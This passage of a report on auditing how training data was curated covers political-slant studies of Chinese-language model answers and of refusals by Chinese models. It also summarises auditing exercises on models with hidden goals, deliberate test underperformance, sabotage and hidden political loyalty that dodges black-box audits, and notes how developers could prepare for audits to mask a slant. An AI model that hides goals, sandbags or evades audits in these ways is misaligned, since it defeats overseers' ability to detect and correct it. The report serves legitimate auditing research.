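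Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a result by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. The test also distinguished between two Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters, one trained on a corpus and the other on the same corpus with duplicates removed. The training order from one run correlated clearly with that run's model and hardly at all with the other's.

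The test normally needs token probabilities, though a tester can estimate them from a model's text output. The researchers offer two other methods for testers who have only text that a suspect model may have written. One looks for overlaps between that text and training documents, and needs several hundred thousand tokens. The other needs only a few hundred tokens but requires retraining copies of the original model on the last part of its data in a new order.

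An auditor of curation can most immediately use the test to confirm that an assistant comes from a particular base model, rather than relying on the developer's word. The training order of OLMo and Pythia is public, so anyone with a product's token probabilities can test whether it derives from one of them. A positive result would link the product to a corpus that anyone can search.

A closed developer could also give an auditor a confidential record of the order in which the model was trained on its documents. If that order predicted how well the model had memorized each document, the auditor could be confident that the record came from the run that produced the model. But the record could still be incomplete. If the developer deleted 100,000 synthetic articles on rent control from it, the remaining documents would still be in the right order, and that order would still predict how well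 the model had memorized them.

### Marks planted before training

Data owners can prepare for an audit by planting marks, such as the random canaries described earlier. A canary has to appear in the corpus word for word, so a developer can find it or stop its model from repeating it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) designed a mark that never appears in the text.

The owner first picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens. Using a model of their own, the owner then searches for other strings that would push a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret itself. The search maximises

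cos( g(secret), Σ g(planted text) )

where g is the direction of a training step and cos measures how closely two directions agree. The owner scatters the planted strings through the dataset. Later, the owner enters the secret prompt into the suspect model and checks whether the secret response is among its most likely next tokens.

The false-positive rate is easy to calculate because the response was random. The models in the experiment had a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, so a model that had never seen the planted text would have a 0.04% chance of including a given token in its top 20. In one test, the researchers used four secrets with one-token responses. The probability of finding all four by chance would be about 3 in 100 trillion.

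Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 billion to 10 billion tokens. They detected planted text that made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, with a p-value below 10^-55. The models did no worse on standard benchmarks. The test needs only a model's top predictions, which some commercial interfaces provide.

Few data owners could reach that share of a commercial corpus. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.003% is 300 million tokens, while the think tank's 400 essays, at 2,000 tokens each, come to 800,000. Like canaries, the planted strings may also be lost in filtering or rewriting, because they read like gibberish.

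A positive result proves that the developer trained on the marked data or on something copied from it. An auditor could adapt the method to curation by publishing matched pages for and against rent control and randomly assigning each side its own marks. If the model responded only to the marks from the pages against rent control, the developer's processing probably treated the two sides differently. The auditor would have to publish the pages before the crawl, on enough websites for the marks to have a detectable effect on the model.

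### What complete records allow

Research on fully open models shows what auditors could do with complete records. Banaei and colleagues needed OLMo's published data and training order to know which batches to change in their midtraining experiment, and Ceron and colleagues needed them to compare the corpus with the model stage by stage.

C4 is the best example for filtering. Researchers could measure the side effects of its forbidden-word list only because they had both the list and the original Common Crawl pages. With only the final dataset, they could have searched for pages mentioning gay or lesbian people, but they could not have worked out how many the filter had removed.

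Published records and tools are also limited evidence of intent. A reader can run a published classifier on pages about rent control and measure how many it rejects from each side of the debate, but the results won't show whether its makers ever considered housing. The developers of the leading commercial models, who have more to lose by publishing, keep their records secret.

### Secrecy and confidential audits

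Copyright is probably the most pressing reason for that secrecy. The EU designed its summary partly to help rights holders enforce their claims, so disclosing more detail may expose a developer to more lawsuits. Developers also consider their filters and mixture weights trade secrets, since rivals could copy them without paying for the experiments behind them. The Commission accepts this argument for curation methods, but xAI's version did not convince the California court because the company described its secrets too vaguely.

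Security justifies hiding some parts of the record more than others. Someone who knows a filter's exact rules can write malicious text that gets past it, and a list of pages removed for describing how to make pathogens would help terrorists find those instructions. The same concern hardly applies to pages about rent control, and a developer could release the rejection rates for ordinary political subjects without releasing the filter.

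A confidential audit avoids most of these problems. The auditor signs a nondisclosure agreement, examines the data on computers the developer controls, and publishes only the findings the agreement allows. Courts already use similar arrangements. In its copyright case against OpenAI, the New York Times searched the company's training data on virtual machines OpenAI provided, according to a letter the newspaper's lawyers filed in November 2024.

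The auditor could test a filter for political bias by writing 1,000 pairs of articles, matched for length and quality, with one article in each pair supporting rent control and the other opposing it. The developer would run them through the filter, and the auditor would publish the rejection rate for each side. The difference between the rates would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, small enough to detect a filter like developer A's. To test a rewriting system such as the one Musk proposed, the auditor could submit neutral articles and have people from both sides of the debate judge the two versions without knowing which was the original.

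The developer might show the auditor a clean filter and use another one in production. Publishing hashes of the filter and the pool before training would make this harder, because the auditor could check the files against them. A regulator who doubted the result could later ask for the same files. The auditor also needs to be independent, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also choose which topics are tested. An auditor allowed to test only immigration and abortion will not find a filter on rent control.

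Confidentiality helps less with the copyright problem. An auditor who searches the pool for housing articles may come across thousands of pirated books, and a court could order the auditor to testify about them. Developers may therefore refuse an audit of political bias because of the copyright risk, so an auditor should not take a refusal as evidence of a slant.

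## Two investigations of Chinese political slant in language models

Two investigations from 2026 show what outsiders can learn without a developer's records. The first found that American chatbots answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English, and traced this to newspaper text scripted by the Chinese state. The second found that models from Chinese companies refuse political questions far more often than American models do, and argued that training data alone could not explain the difference.

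### Scripted text in public and commercial corpora

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, started from two collections of Chinese news, both of which they call state-coordinated media. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had identified as following a script from the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

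They looked for this text in CulturaX, a public dataset drawn from Common Crawl with about 190 million Chinese documents. For each pair of documents, they compared five-word sequences using the cosine similarity

Σ a(i) · b(i) / √(Σ a(i)² · Σ b(i)²)

where a(i) and b(i) are the number of times sequence i appears in each document. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. If an article has 500 different sequences and a web page has 2,000, they must share 200 to reach that score. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a common source.

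About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share was 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The research team's Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common than Chinese Wikipedia. That figure compares matching news text anywhere on the web with only the pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for the news, the ratio was about 12.

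Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all those sites would have kept the other 88%. Most of that 88% contained passages of official wording that had spread across the Chinese internet.

CulturaX shows that state-coordinated text can enter a corpus without anyone selecting it for its politics, but not what OpenAI or Anthropic used. To find out, the researchers ran a phrase-completion test, which needs only black-box access:

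1. A regression picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other web text, and 1,000 phrases typical of the other text.
2. Each model received the first ten words of a phrase and continued it.
3. The researchers counted how many characters they would have to change to turn the continuation into the real ending, and divided by the length of the longer string. A result below 0.4 counted as memorised.

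Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary web phrases. An obvious objection is that official slogans are easy to guess. The researchers tested this by measuring the entropy of each opening,

H = −Σ p(i) · log p(i)

where p(i) is how often ending i follows the opening in a sample of CulturaX. An opening with only one recorded ending scores zero. This was true of 44% of the ordinary phrases but only 6% of the state-coordinated ones, so the state-coordinated endings were, if anything, harder to guess.

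The models also completed 37 different three-sentence passages from scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. Claude Opus reproduced the ending of one passage exactly. Some of the other passages were condolence messages from Xi, and a model could partly reconstruct their standard wording from similar messages.

These results make it unlikely that the companies filtered out all such text, but they don't show how much remained or which websites it came from. The test also works best on phrases that thousands of pages repeat. A think tank's 400 essays on rent control, each published once, would probably produce too few completions to detect.

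### Adding scripted news to a model

A model can memorise propaganda without adopting its views. To test how propaganda affects a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, one on unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, and one on Chinese web pages without state-coordinated text. They matched the two sets of news articles by broad topic, year and length. They then gave all three copies and the original model the same fine-tuning on 6,706 mostly English instructions.

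The researchers asked 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each copy's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles (at most 3.3 million tokens), the copy's answer was more favourable nearly 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the training had no effect. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

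The original model described China as autocratic. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was not autocratic and described it as a democracy. The copy trained on unscripted news also answered that China was not autocratic, but described the system as a hybrid, while the copy trained on web pages still described China as autocratic.

The comparison with unscripted news makes it less likely that the effect came simply from training on Chinese text or from the subjects covered. But the topic matching was coarse, and the 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. The model was also trained on the articles just before fine-tuning, when new text has the most influence. Translating the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese weakened the effect, so a commercial model with extensive post-training in Chinese might show less of it. The researchers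 repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and got similar results.

The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, which both share some characters and therefore some tokens with Chinese. It was weaker in English. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, they should also favour the Chinese government more when the user writes in Chinese.

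### Comparing answers across prompt languages

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated each answer into the other language so that nine research assistants could compare the pair without knowing which prompt produced which answer. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which was no different from guessing.

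With a language model as judge, the figure for questions about China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the bigger gap. The pattern also held for 952 questions from real users that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, so it did not depend on the researchers' wording.

This design avoids much of the trouble of finding a reference model, because it compares the model with itself. Both answers come from the same weights, so differences in architecture or size can't explain the gap. Questions about other countries also show that the models aren't simply more positive in Chinese. But post-training can differ by language, for example if the people who rate Chinese answers have different views from those who rate English ones. Ordinary Chinese writers may also favour their own country more than foreigners do, without a script from the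 government. The Llama experiment supports this second possibility, since web pages without state-coordinated text moved the answers in the same direction.

To see whether the pattern extended beyond China, the researchers studied 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked models about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English, and compared the answers with a press freedom index. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its national language favoured those in power. Answers to questions about the United States and China, asked in the same languages, generally did not show this pattern.

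The 37-country audit makes it harder to attribute the Chinese result to something peculiar to China or its language, but it still shows only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including how much independent text is online in their languages. The group with the least press freedom includes Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, whose languages are scarce on the web, but also Vietnam and Türkiye, whose languages are not.

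### The replication on newer models

By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic had retired most of the models in it, so the team repeated the phrase-completion test and both audits on newer models. *Model Audit* reports that all nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, still answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Messing, a member of the team, reports a correlation of −0.89 across countries between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language.

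Unlike the original study, the replication excluded questions that a model refused in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. The scores for different models are therefore based on different questions, and the excluded ones may be the most sensitive.

Newer models also completed far more of the state-coordinated phrases, but some of that increase may come from changes to the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the scoring now counts the right ending anywhere in the output, and that newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for older ones. A longer output gives more chances of a match. Comparing state-coordinated and ordinary phrases within one model is safer, because both are tested the same way.

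DeepSeek V4 Pro exposed a weakness in comparing languages. Its answer in Chinese was the more favourable one only 59% of the time, which looks like a mild slant. But its English answers were already strongly favourable to China and described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy". To detect this, *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models' answers in the same language, using the Bradley–Terry formula

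P(A is judged more favourable than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is a strength score estimated from all the comparisons. DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds were about 40 times the average model's, so it would be judged more favourable to China than an average model about 98% of the time. An auditor who compared only languages would have missed most of its slant.

### A slant that no developer chose

Waight and colleagues write that "No single piece of evidence is decisive on its own", and that each result has other, possibly more benign explanations. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six studies together. Their argument is weakest on the size of the effect. Nobody has trained a commercial model without the state-coordinated text, so it is unknown how much of the gap between Chinese and English answers that text accounts for.

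If they are right, this slant came from the web, and none of the evidence suggests OpenAI or Anthropic wanted it. The Chinese government chose the text, but for newspaper readers rather than language models. The team says in Good Authority that it has no evidence of governments having deliberately tried to influence language models, though it expects them to try. An auditor who had seen only GPT-4o's answers in Chinese might have suspected OpenAI of favouring Beijing. The CulturaX search provides a more ordinary explanation, because a company that simply crawled the Chinese web would have collected the same text.

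That explanation works less well for DeepSeek. In the original paper, DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o did on 99% of the questions, in both languages. Both companies could crawl the Chinese web, so something else probably explains the difference between their models.

### Refusals by Chinese companies' models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compared models from different developers. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models from China (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five from the United States (two versions of Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The questions came from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked nearly every model each question in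 100 separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals, and some were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

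Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required AI companies to uphold "core socialist values", use lawful training data and prevent illegal content. Pan and Xu suspect that companies restrict political answers to comply. Their argument against other explanations runs as follows:

1. If text from China's censored web caused the refusals, models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English.
2. They do, but this difference is much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.
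3. Training data therefore cannot explain the whole difference between the two groups.
4. If cultural context, customers' preferences or weaker technology explained the rest, the Chinese models should also refuse more often on less sensitive subjects.
5. On 30 less sensitive questions, the two groups differed much less.
6. Compliance with government rules therefore remains a plausible cause.

Pan and Xu state their conclusion cautiously. Their study is observational, and they accept that training data and engineering choices may explain part of the difference. The comparison between languages covers only three of the Chinese models, because they tested Ernie Bot only in Chinese.

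### Could filtered pretraining produce the same pattern?

The argument assumes that training data affects one language much more than another. This is reasonable for unfiltered web text, and the Llama experiment supports it, but it fails if the developer filters the corpus. If a developer removes pages about the 1989 Tiananmen killings in both Chinese and English, the model will know little about them in either language. Its answers about the killings will then differ little between the two languages but a lot from GPT-4o's. On harmless subjects, the model will answer normally.

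The table shows what pattern each cause would be expected to produce.

| Cause | Difference between prompt languages | Difference from American models | On less sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored web text, with no further filtering | Large | Mainly in Chinese | Small |
| Pretraining filter on Chinese text only | Large | Mainly in Chinese | Small |
| Pretraining filter on both languages | Small | Large in both | Small |
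| Post-training that teaches refusal in both languages | Small | Large in both | Small |
| Blocking software outside the model | Small | Large in both | Small |

Pan and Xu's results fit the last three rows about equally well. They are evidence against the companies having passively inherited the whole pattern from the web, but they do not rule out deliberate curation of the corpus.

The last column doesn't help to separate the causes. Pan and Xu confirmed that a subject was less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about it. The Chinese web therefore still has text on these subjects, and a model trained on that text with no further restrictions should also do better on them. The case against inherited training data depends almost entirely on the comparison between languages.

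A model trained on a filtered corpus would give vague or false answers, such as the one about Liu Xiaobo, more often than it would refuse. ChatGLM's standard reply, an apology that as an AI assistant it can only provide objective information, looks much more like the result of post-training or a scripted block. But Pan and Xu detected refusals by searching short answers for phrases that included "I do not know" as well as "I cannot", so some of the refusals they counted could be admissions of ignorance. Their data are public, so another researcher could count the two kinds separately.

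The timing of the rules is equally ambiguous. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one of the four released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu call this suggestive but note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it. Even if the rules caused the later refusals, companies could have complied by changing their corpora. China's internet regulator reported in 2025 that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and set strict standards for web crawling. That was two years after the BaiChuan model in the study, so it can't explain those results. It does show that enforcement can extend to pretraining data.

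Evidence from other models suggests that post-training is at least part of the cause. For example, the DeepSeek version of Llama refuses questions that Llama answers. The China-sensitive activations in Qwen and the Communist Party features found with crosscoders also came from post-trained assistants. None of this establishes the cause in the four models that Pan and Xu tested.

Some refusals may not come from the model. Ernie Bot sometimes told users to change the subject and then erased the conversation, which suggests that separate software was monitoring what users and the model wrote. It is also hard to tell who made a model from its refusal rate. In *Model Audit*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Pro's 22.5%.

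An auditor could narrow down the causes by running the completion test for missing knowledge on the Chinese companies' base models, where these are available. If a base model can identify Liu Xiaobo, the refusals were introduced after pretraining. If it fails in both languages but passes on the control facts, a pretraining filter becomes the better explanation.

### What would have shown deliberate curation

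Waight and colleagues had stronger evidence about where a slant came from, while Pan and Xu had stronger evidence that companies meant to restrict answers. Neither team had both kinds of evidence for the same model.

| | Waight and colleagues | Pan and Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | Known state-coordinated articles, a public corpus, an open model to train further, and commercial models' answers in many languages | Nine models' answers to 145 questions, mostly in both Chinese and English |
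| Whether a slant exists | Yes: commercial models answer more favourably about China in Chinese | Yes: Chinese companies' models refuse far more political questions |
| Training stage | Probably pretraining: the models had seen such text, and adding it to an open model shifted the answers | Unknown: a corpus filter, post-training and blocking software all fit |
| Whether someone chose it | No sign that the developers did; the state scripted the text for newspaper readers | Probably, given the legal rules and the focus on sensitive subjects, but the study can't prove it |
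| What would have shown deliberate curation | Records of a developer repeating state-coordinated pages, or removing critical ones, because of their politics | Discarded pages and filter code showing that a company removed censored subjects, and a base model that lacks the same facts |

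## Measuring an audit's errors and combining its results

Researchers can't check the findings of the two investigations of Chinese political slant, because the companies haven't disclosed how they chose their training text. To measure how often an audit is right, researchers need models whose curation they know. An organiser trains some models on curated corpora and others, the controls, without that curation, then asks auditors who haven't seen the labels to identify the curated models.

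The results give the false-positive rate, which is the share of controls that the auditors wrongly flag, and the power, which is the share of curated models that they correctly flag. The auditors should know that a model may be clean, as the AI auditor did in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026). Otherwise they are likely to keep looking until they find something.

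### Blind exercises so far

The published audit exercises concern hidden behaviours in general rather than corpus curation. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model and asked them to find its hidden goal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents attempting the same task. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them.

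Two other exercises included benign models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) asked auditors to find models that deliberately did badly on tests. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work openly.

| Exercise | What the auditors used | Benign controls | Result |
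|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | Varying access | None | Three of four teams found the goal |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | Chat, white-box tools and a search of the training data | None | Single agents succeeded 13% of the time, pooled groups 42% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, AI agent | Chat | None | 35.5% success |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, AI agent | Chat and the best black-box tool | None | 58.0% success |
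| Treutlein and colleagues, AI auditor alone | Conversations with the models | Two | Found one of three saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with AI auditor | The same conversations | Two | Classified all five models correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, human team | Answers and activations, later also fine-tuning | Three | Misjudged most of the models |

More access to a model's internals did not always help. In AuditBench, the best tool was a second language model that wrote varied openings for the target to continue. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest models to audit but lowered it on the hardest ones.

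The AuditBench behaviour closest to a political slant was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific legislation. On one version of a model with this behaviour, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder (which breaks activations into features), and 15 with the best black-box tool. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits rarely exposed a model's hidden loyalty to a politician, even when the auditors knew which politician to ask about.

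AuditBench can't provide a false-positive rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. Its scoring is also generous, since the agent makes ten guesses and succeeds if one is right. An auditor who accused a developer of ten kinds of curation and was right about one would do a lot of harm. *Distill to Detect* (2026) was stricter and required the auditor to name the exact preference, such as a preference for Fanta. Under a similar rule for curation, the auditor would have to report that the model "opposes rent control" rather than that it "has a political bias".

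The exercises with controls show how easily auditors can suspect a benign model. Taylor and colleagues gave some benign models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the auditors at first suspected every benign model. The researchers say they had too few models to estimate error rates. In Treutlein and colleagues' exercise, the two benign models behaved worse than the commercial version of Claude, so an auditor who compared the models with that version would have found all five suspicious.

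### How the behaviours were planted

In AuditBench and both exercises with benign controls, the organisers started from finished assistants and fine-tuned them further. That may have made the behaviours easier to find than a slant introduced in pretraining. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a single subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. At identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning, an AI agent that could see these changes did more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the model. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace.

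Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models by several methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The training method still strongly affected detection. In one test, activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations, identified the behaviour 41% of the time in directly trained models but only 16% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. Mixing in unrelated text did not reliably make detection harder, contrary to the earlier finding. The researchers expect behaviours from earlier training stages to be harder to detect, but they tested only post-training.

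Fine-tuning can also cause unrelated damage that identifies a model as a test model. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) recreated four AuditBench behaviours by training a Qwen assistant on synthetic documents. Afterwards, the assistant assigned a 53% probability to the Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company, being real, up from 3%. When the researchers instead trained the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the assistant, the probability was 18%. This method, called grafting, approximates midtraining on the same documents with less compute.

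In other ways, curation may be easier to detect than the behaviours in these exercises. The AuditBench models had extra training to stop them confessing, and many showed their behaviour only in narrow circumstances. A model with a slant against rent control may reveal it whenever someone asks. Researchers therefore can't use the published success rates as the power of a curation audit and have to measure that power separately.

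### A test with existing models

The models that Tice and colleagues trained to study AI behaviour are public, so researchers could run a first test without paying for any pretraining. It could work like this:

1. An organiser takes the four main models, in both base and assistant versions, and gives them random names. The models stay on the organiser's servers, since auditors who held the weights could match them to the published files.
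2. The organiser adds a decoy, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' models with biology text filtered out. Tice and colleagues built their unfiltered model from the same project's unfiltered one, so the decoy would be similar except for curation on another subject.
3. Auditors who have never worked with these models receive black-box access, then token probabilities, then the base versions. They record a verdict at each stage.
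4. For each model, they estimate the probability that someone removed text about AI, added favourable text or added unfavourable text.
5. The organiser reveals the labels and scores the verdicts.

Some of the models would be hard to tell apart. For example, the unfiltered base model and the one trained on misaligned documents tied on the held-out questions. Post-training reversed the ranking of these two models on the main questions, so auditors without the base versions would probably get the direction of the curation wrong.

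One such test could not establish an error rate. If the auditors knew that the four main models had four different labels, random guessing would match all four 4% of the time and at least two 29% of the time. With one model per corpus, chance differences between runs could also look like curation. If an audit raises no false alarms on n controls, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is

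1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 controls without a single false alarm, which would cost about $2.1 million at the price of Tice and colleagues' runs. Grafting could supply many more curated test models at a lower cost, but it approximates only midtraining.

The four main models also share an architecture and training recipe, which makes the unfiltered one a far better reference than real auditors have. The organiser could forbid comparisons among the models and allow only an outside reference, as Taylor and colleagues did. The test would still leave out political views, rewritten text, very large models and heavy reinforcement learning. It also couldn't measure how well auditors distinguish a deliberate slant from an accidental one, because all the curation was deliberate.

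### What one positive result is worth

Suppose such exercises show that an audit has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. An auditor who applies it to 40 topics will get two false alarms on average from a model whose data was not curated on any of them. If the topics are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a positive result on one topic supports curation:

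LR = P(positive if curated) / P(positive if not curated) = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

The auditor multiplies the odds before the test, called the prior odds, by this ratio to get the odds after it. If the prior odds that the developer curated a given topic are 1 to 50, a positive result raises the odds to 16 to 50, a probability of 24%. The probability is still below half because there are 50 uncurated topics for every curated one, and they produce an average of 2.5 false alarms, compared with 0.8 correct detections.

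A stricter threshold makes a positive result more convincing but misses more real cases. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by the 40 topics gives 0.125% per topic, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the power falls from 80% to about 30%, so the audit misses about 70% of curated topics. The likelihood ratio rises to about 240, so a positive result gives odds of nearly 5 to 1 in favour of curation. The auditor could instead use the looser threshold to pick out topics, then test those again with new questions.

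The accuracy of these calculations depends on the controls. If the controls all came from one balanced corpus, their false-positive rate would omit false positives caused by slants that models pick up from the web by accident. Suppose a fifth of uncurated models have such a slant on a topic, and the test detects it 80% of the time. The real false-positive rate for curation is then 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 20%. The likelihood ratio drops from 16 to 4, and a positive result gives odds of curation of only about 1 to 12.

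The prior odds are a judgement, and readers will disagree about them. A developer's public promise to rewrite its corpus would justify higher prior odds than silence. The auditor should publish the likelihood ratio as well as the final odds, so that readers can apply it to their own prior odds.

### Tests that share a reference model

If two tests are independent, the auditor can multiply their likelihood ratios. Two positive results with a ratio of 16 each would turn odds of 1 to 50 into about 5 to 1. But suppose the auditor compares the target with a single reference model, once through survey questions and once through completions. If that model favours rent control unusually strongly, an ordinary target will look slanted against rent control on both tests.

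Say that the reference model is unusual in this way 4% of the time, and that both tests then wrongly flag an uncurated target. Each test has a false-positive rate of 5%, so the shared cause accounts for most of it. The tests wrongly agree about 4% of the time, whereas independent tests would do so only 0.25% of the time. If both detect a curated target 64% of the time, the combined ratio is 0.64 / 0.04, or 16. The second positive result has added nothing. In general, the auditor should use

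new odds = prior odds × LR(A) × LR(B, given the result of A)

where the last term asks how much more likely B's result is under curation once A's result is known. In this example it is 1. New questions would not help, because they would leave the same reference model in place. Tests can also share a language model that judges the answers, a set of translated questions or a collection of comparison texts. Pooling more documents doesn't remove an error that affects all of them either.

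A second test adds more if it can fail only for different reasons. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, describe one that needs no reference model. They fine-tune a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small fraction, p, of the trainable weights change. The score is

R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after this training, and e(1) is how strongly it does so when all the trainable weights can change. A model that already has the tendency should need fewer changes. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for a habit that other researchers had found in a Qwen model, claiming to have run code that it had not run. It was zero for two behaviours that they had not found.

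An auditor could compare a model's score for opposing rent control with its scores for opposing other policies that serve as controls. An unusual reference model couldn't cause a false alarm in that test, but some positions may be easier to learn than others. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit, so its likelihood ratio is unknown.

### Choices to fix in advance

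The auditor should register the topics, questions and control topics before testing, and report every result. If the auditor notices an interesting topic during the work, they can test it in a second audit with new questions.

Controls are more useful if every model gets the same questions. Haselhorst and colleagues used one fixed pool of prompts for all their suspect models. They used the Harry Potter prompts to test the model with a planted Harry Potter behaviour, and the other models' results on those prompts as controls. An auditor could put the rent control questions to models suspected of a slant on immigration, and the immigration questions to models suspected of a slant on rent control.

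The plan should list the reference models and specify how the auditor will replace one that becomes unavailable. It should also specify what happens if the references disagree, because the choice of reference would have changed the verdict on Treutlein and colleagues' benign models.

Thresholds need the same treatment. Taylor and colleagues let their auditors win only if they were at least 90% confident that each underperforming model was underperforming, and at most 50% confident that each benign one was. People who build test models should also decide how strongly a planted behaviour must show before missing it counts as a failure. Kane and colleagues registered such a criterion and tested only the seven AuditBench models that met it.

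Finally, before seeing the results, the auditor should write down the conclusion that each possible result would justify. This makes it much harder to later claim that a model "was rigged" when the result shows only that it "differs from six reference models."

### Developers who expect the audit

A developer that knows which questions are coming can correct the model's answers to those questions while leaving the slant elsewhere. This mainly weakens a negative result as evidence. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the likelihood ratio of a negative result is 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.21, which lowers an auditor's initial suspicion of 50% to 17%. If the developer's preparation has cut the power to 30%, the ratio is 0.74 and the suspicion falls only to 42%.

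The auditor usually won't know how much the developer prepared, so a blind exercise should include some organisers who know the method and try to defeat it. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with activation-matched fine-tuning and found that suppressing the signal also weakened the planted behaviour. This result is encouraging for one method and for behaviours with narrow triggers, but it doesn't show that other tests would be as hard to defeat.

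Keeping the audit plan secret helps, and the auditor can still register it by publishing a hash before the audit and the plan itself afterwards. The auditor can also use new questions each time and hold back some tests until the developer has finished training the model.

### What an auditor may conclude

Each of the following conclusions needs its own evidence. A very small p-value for the first one does not justify any of the others.

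| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model differs from comparable models on this topic | A gap outside the range of several reference models and larger than the gaps on control topics, using questions and thresholds fixed in advance |
| The difference arose before post-training | A similar gap between the base models, and confirmation that the assistant came from the base model tested |
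| The training text probably contributed | Evidence about the text itself, such as a well-matched dataset inference test or a gap in knowledge that ordinary causes don't explain, plus an experiment in which similar text shifted a comparable model |
| The developer's curation caused the slant | The pages before and after processing, the filters or rewriting prompts and the mixture weights, plus retraining without the suspected step |
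| The developer deliberately curated the corpus to promote this view | All of the above, plus evidence of purpose, such as internal instructions or a classifier trained to select pages by their position |

A negative result never justifies concluding that the model is unbiased. The auditor can instead write, for example, that the audit found no slant on rent control and would have detected a slant of 12 points or more 80% of the time, provided the developer had not prepared for the questions.
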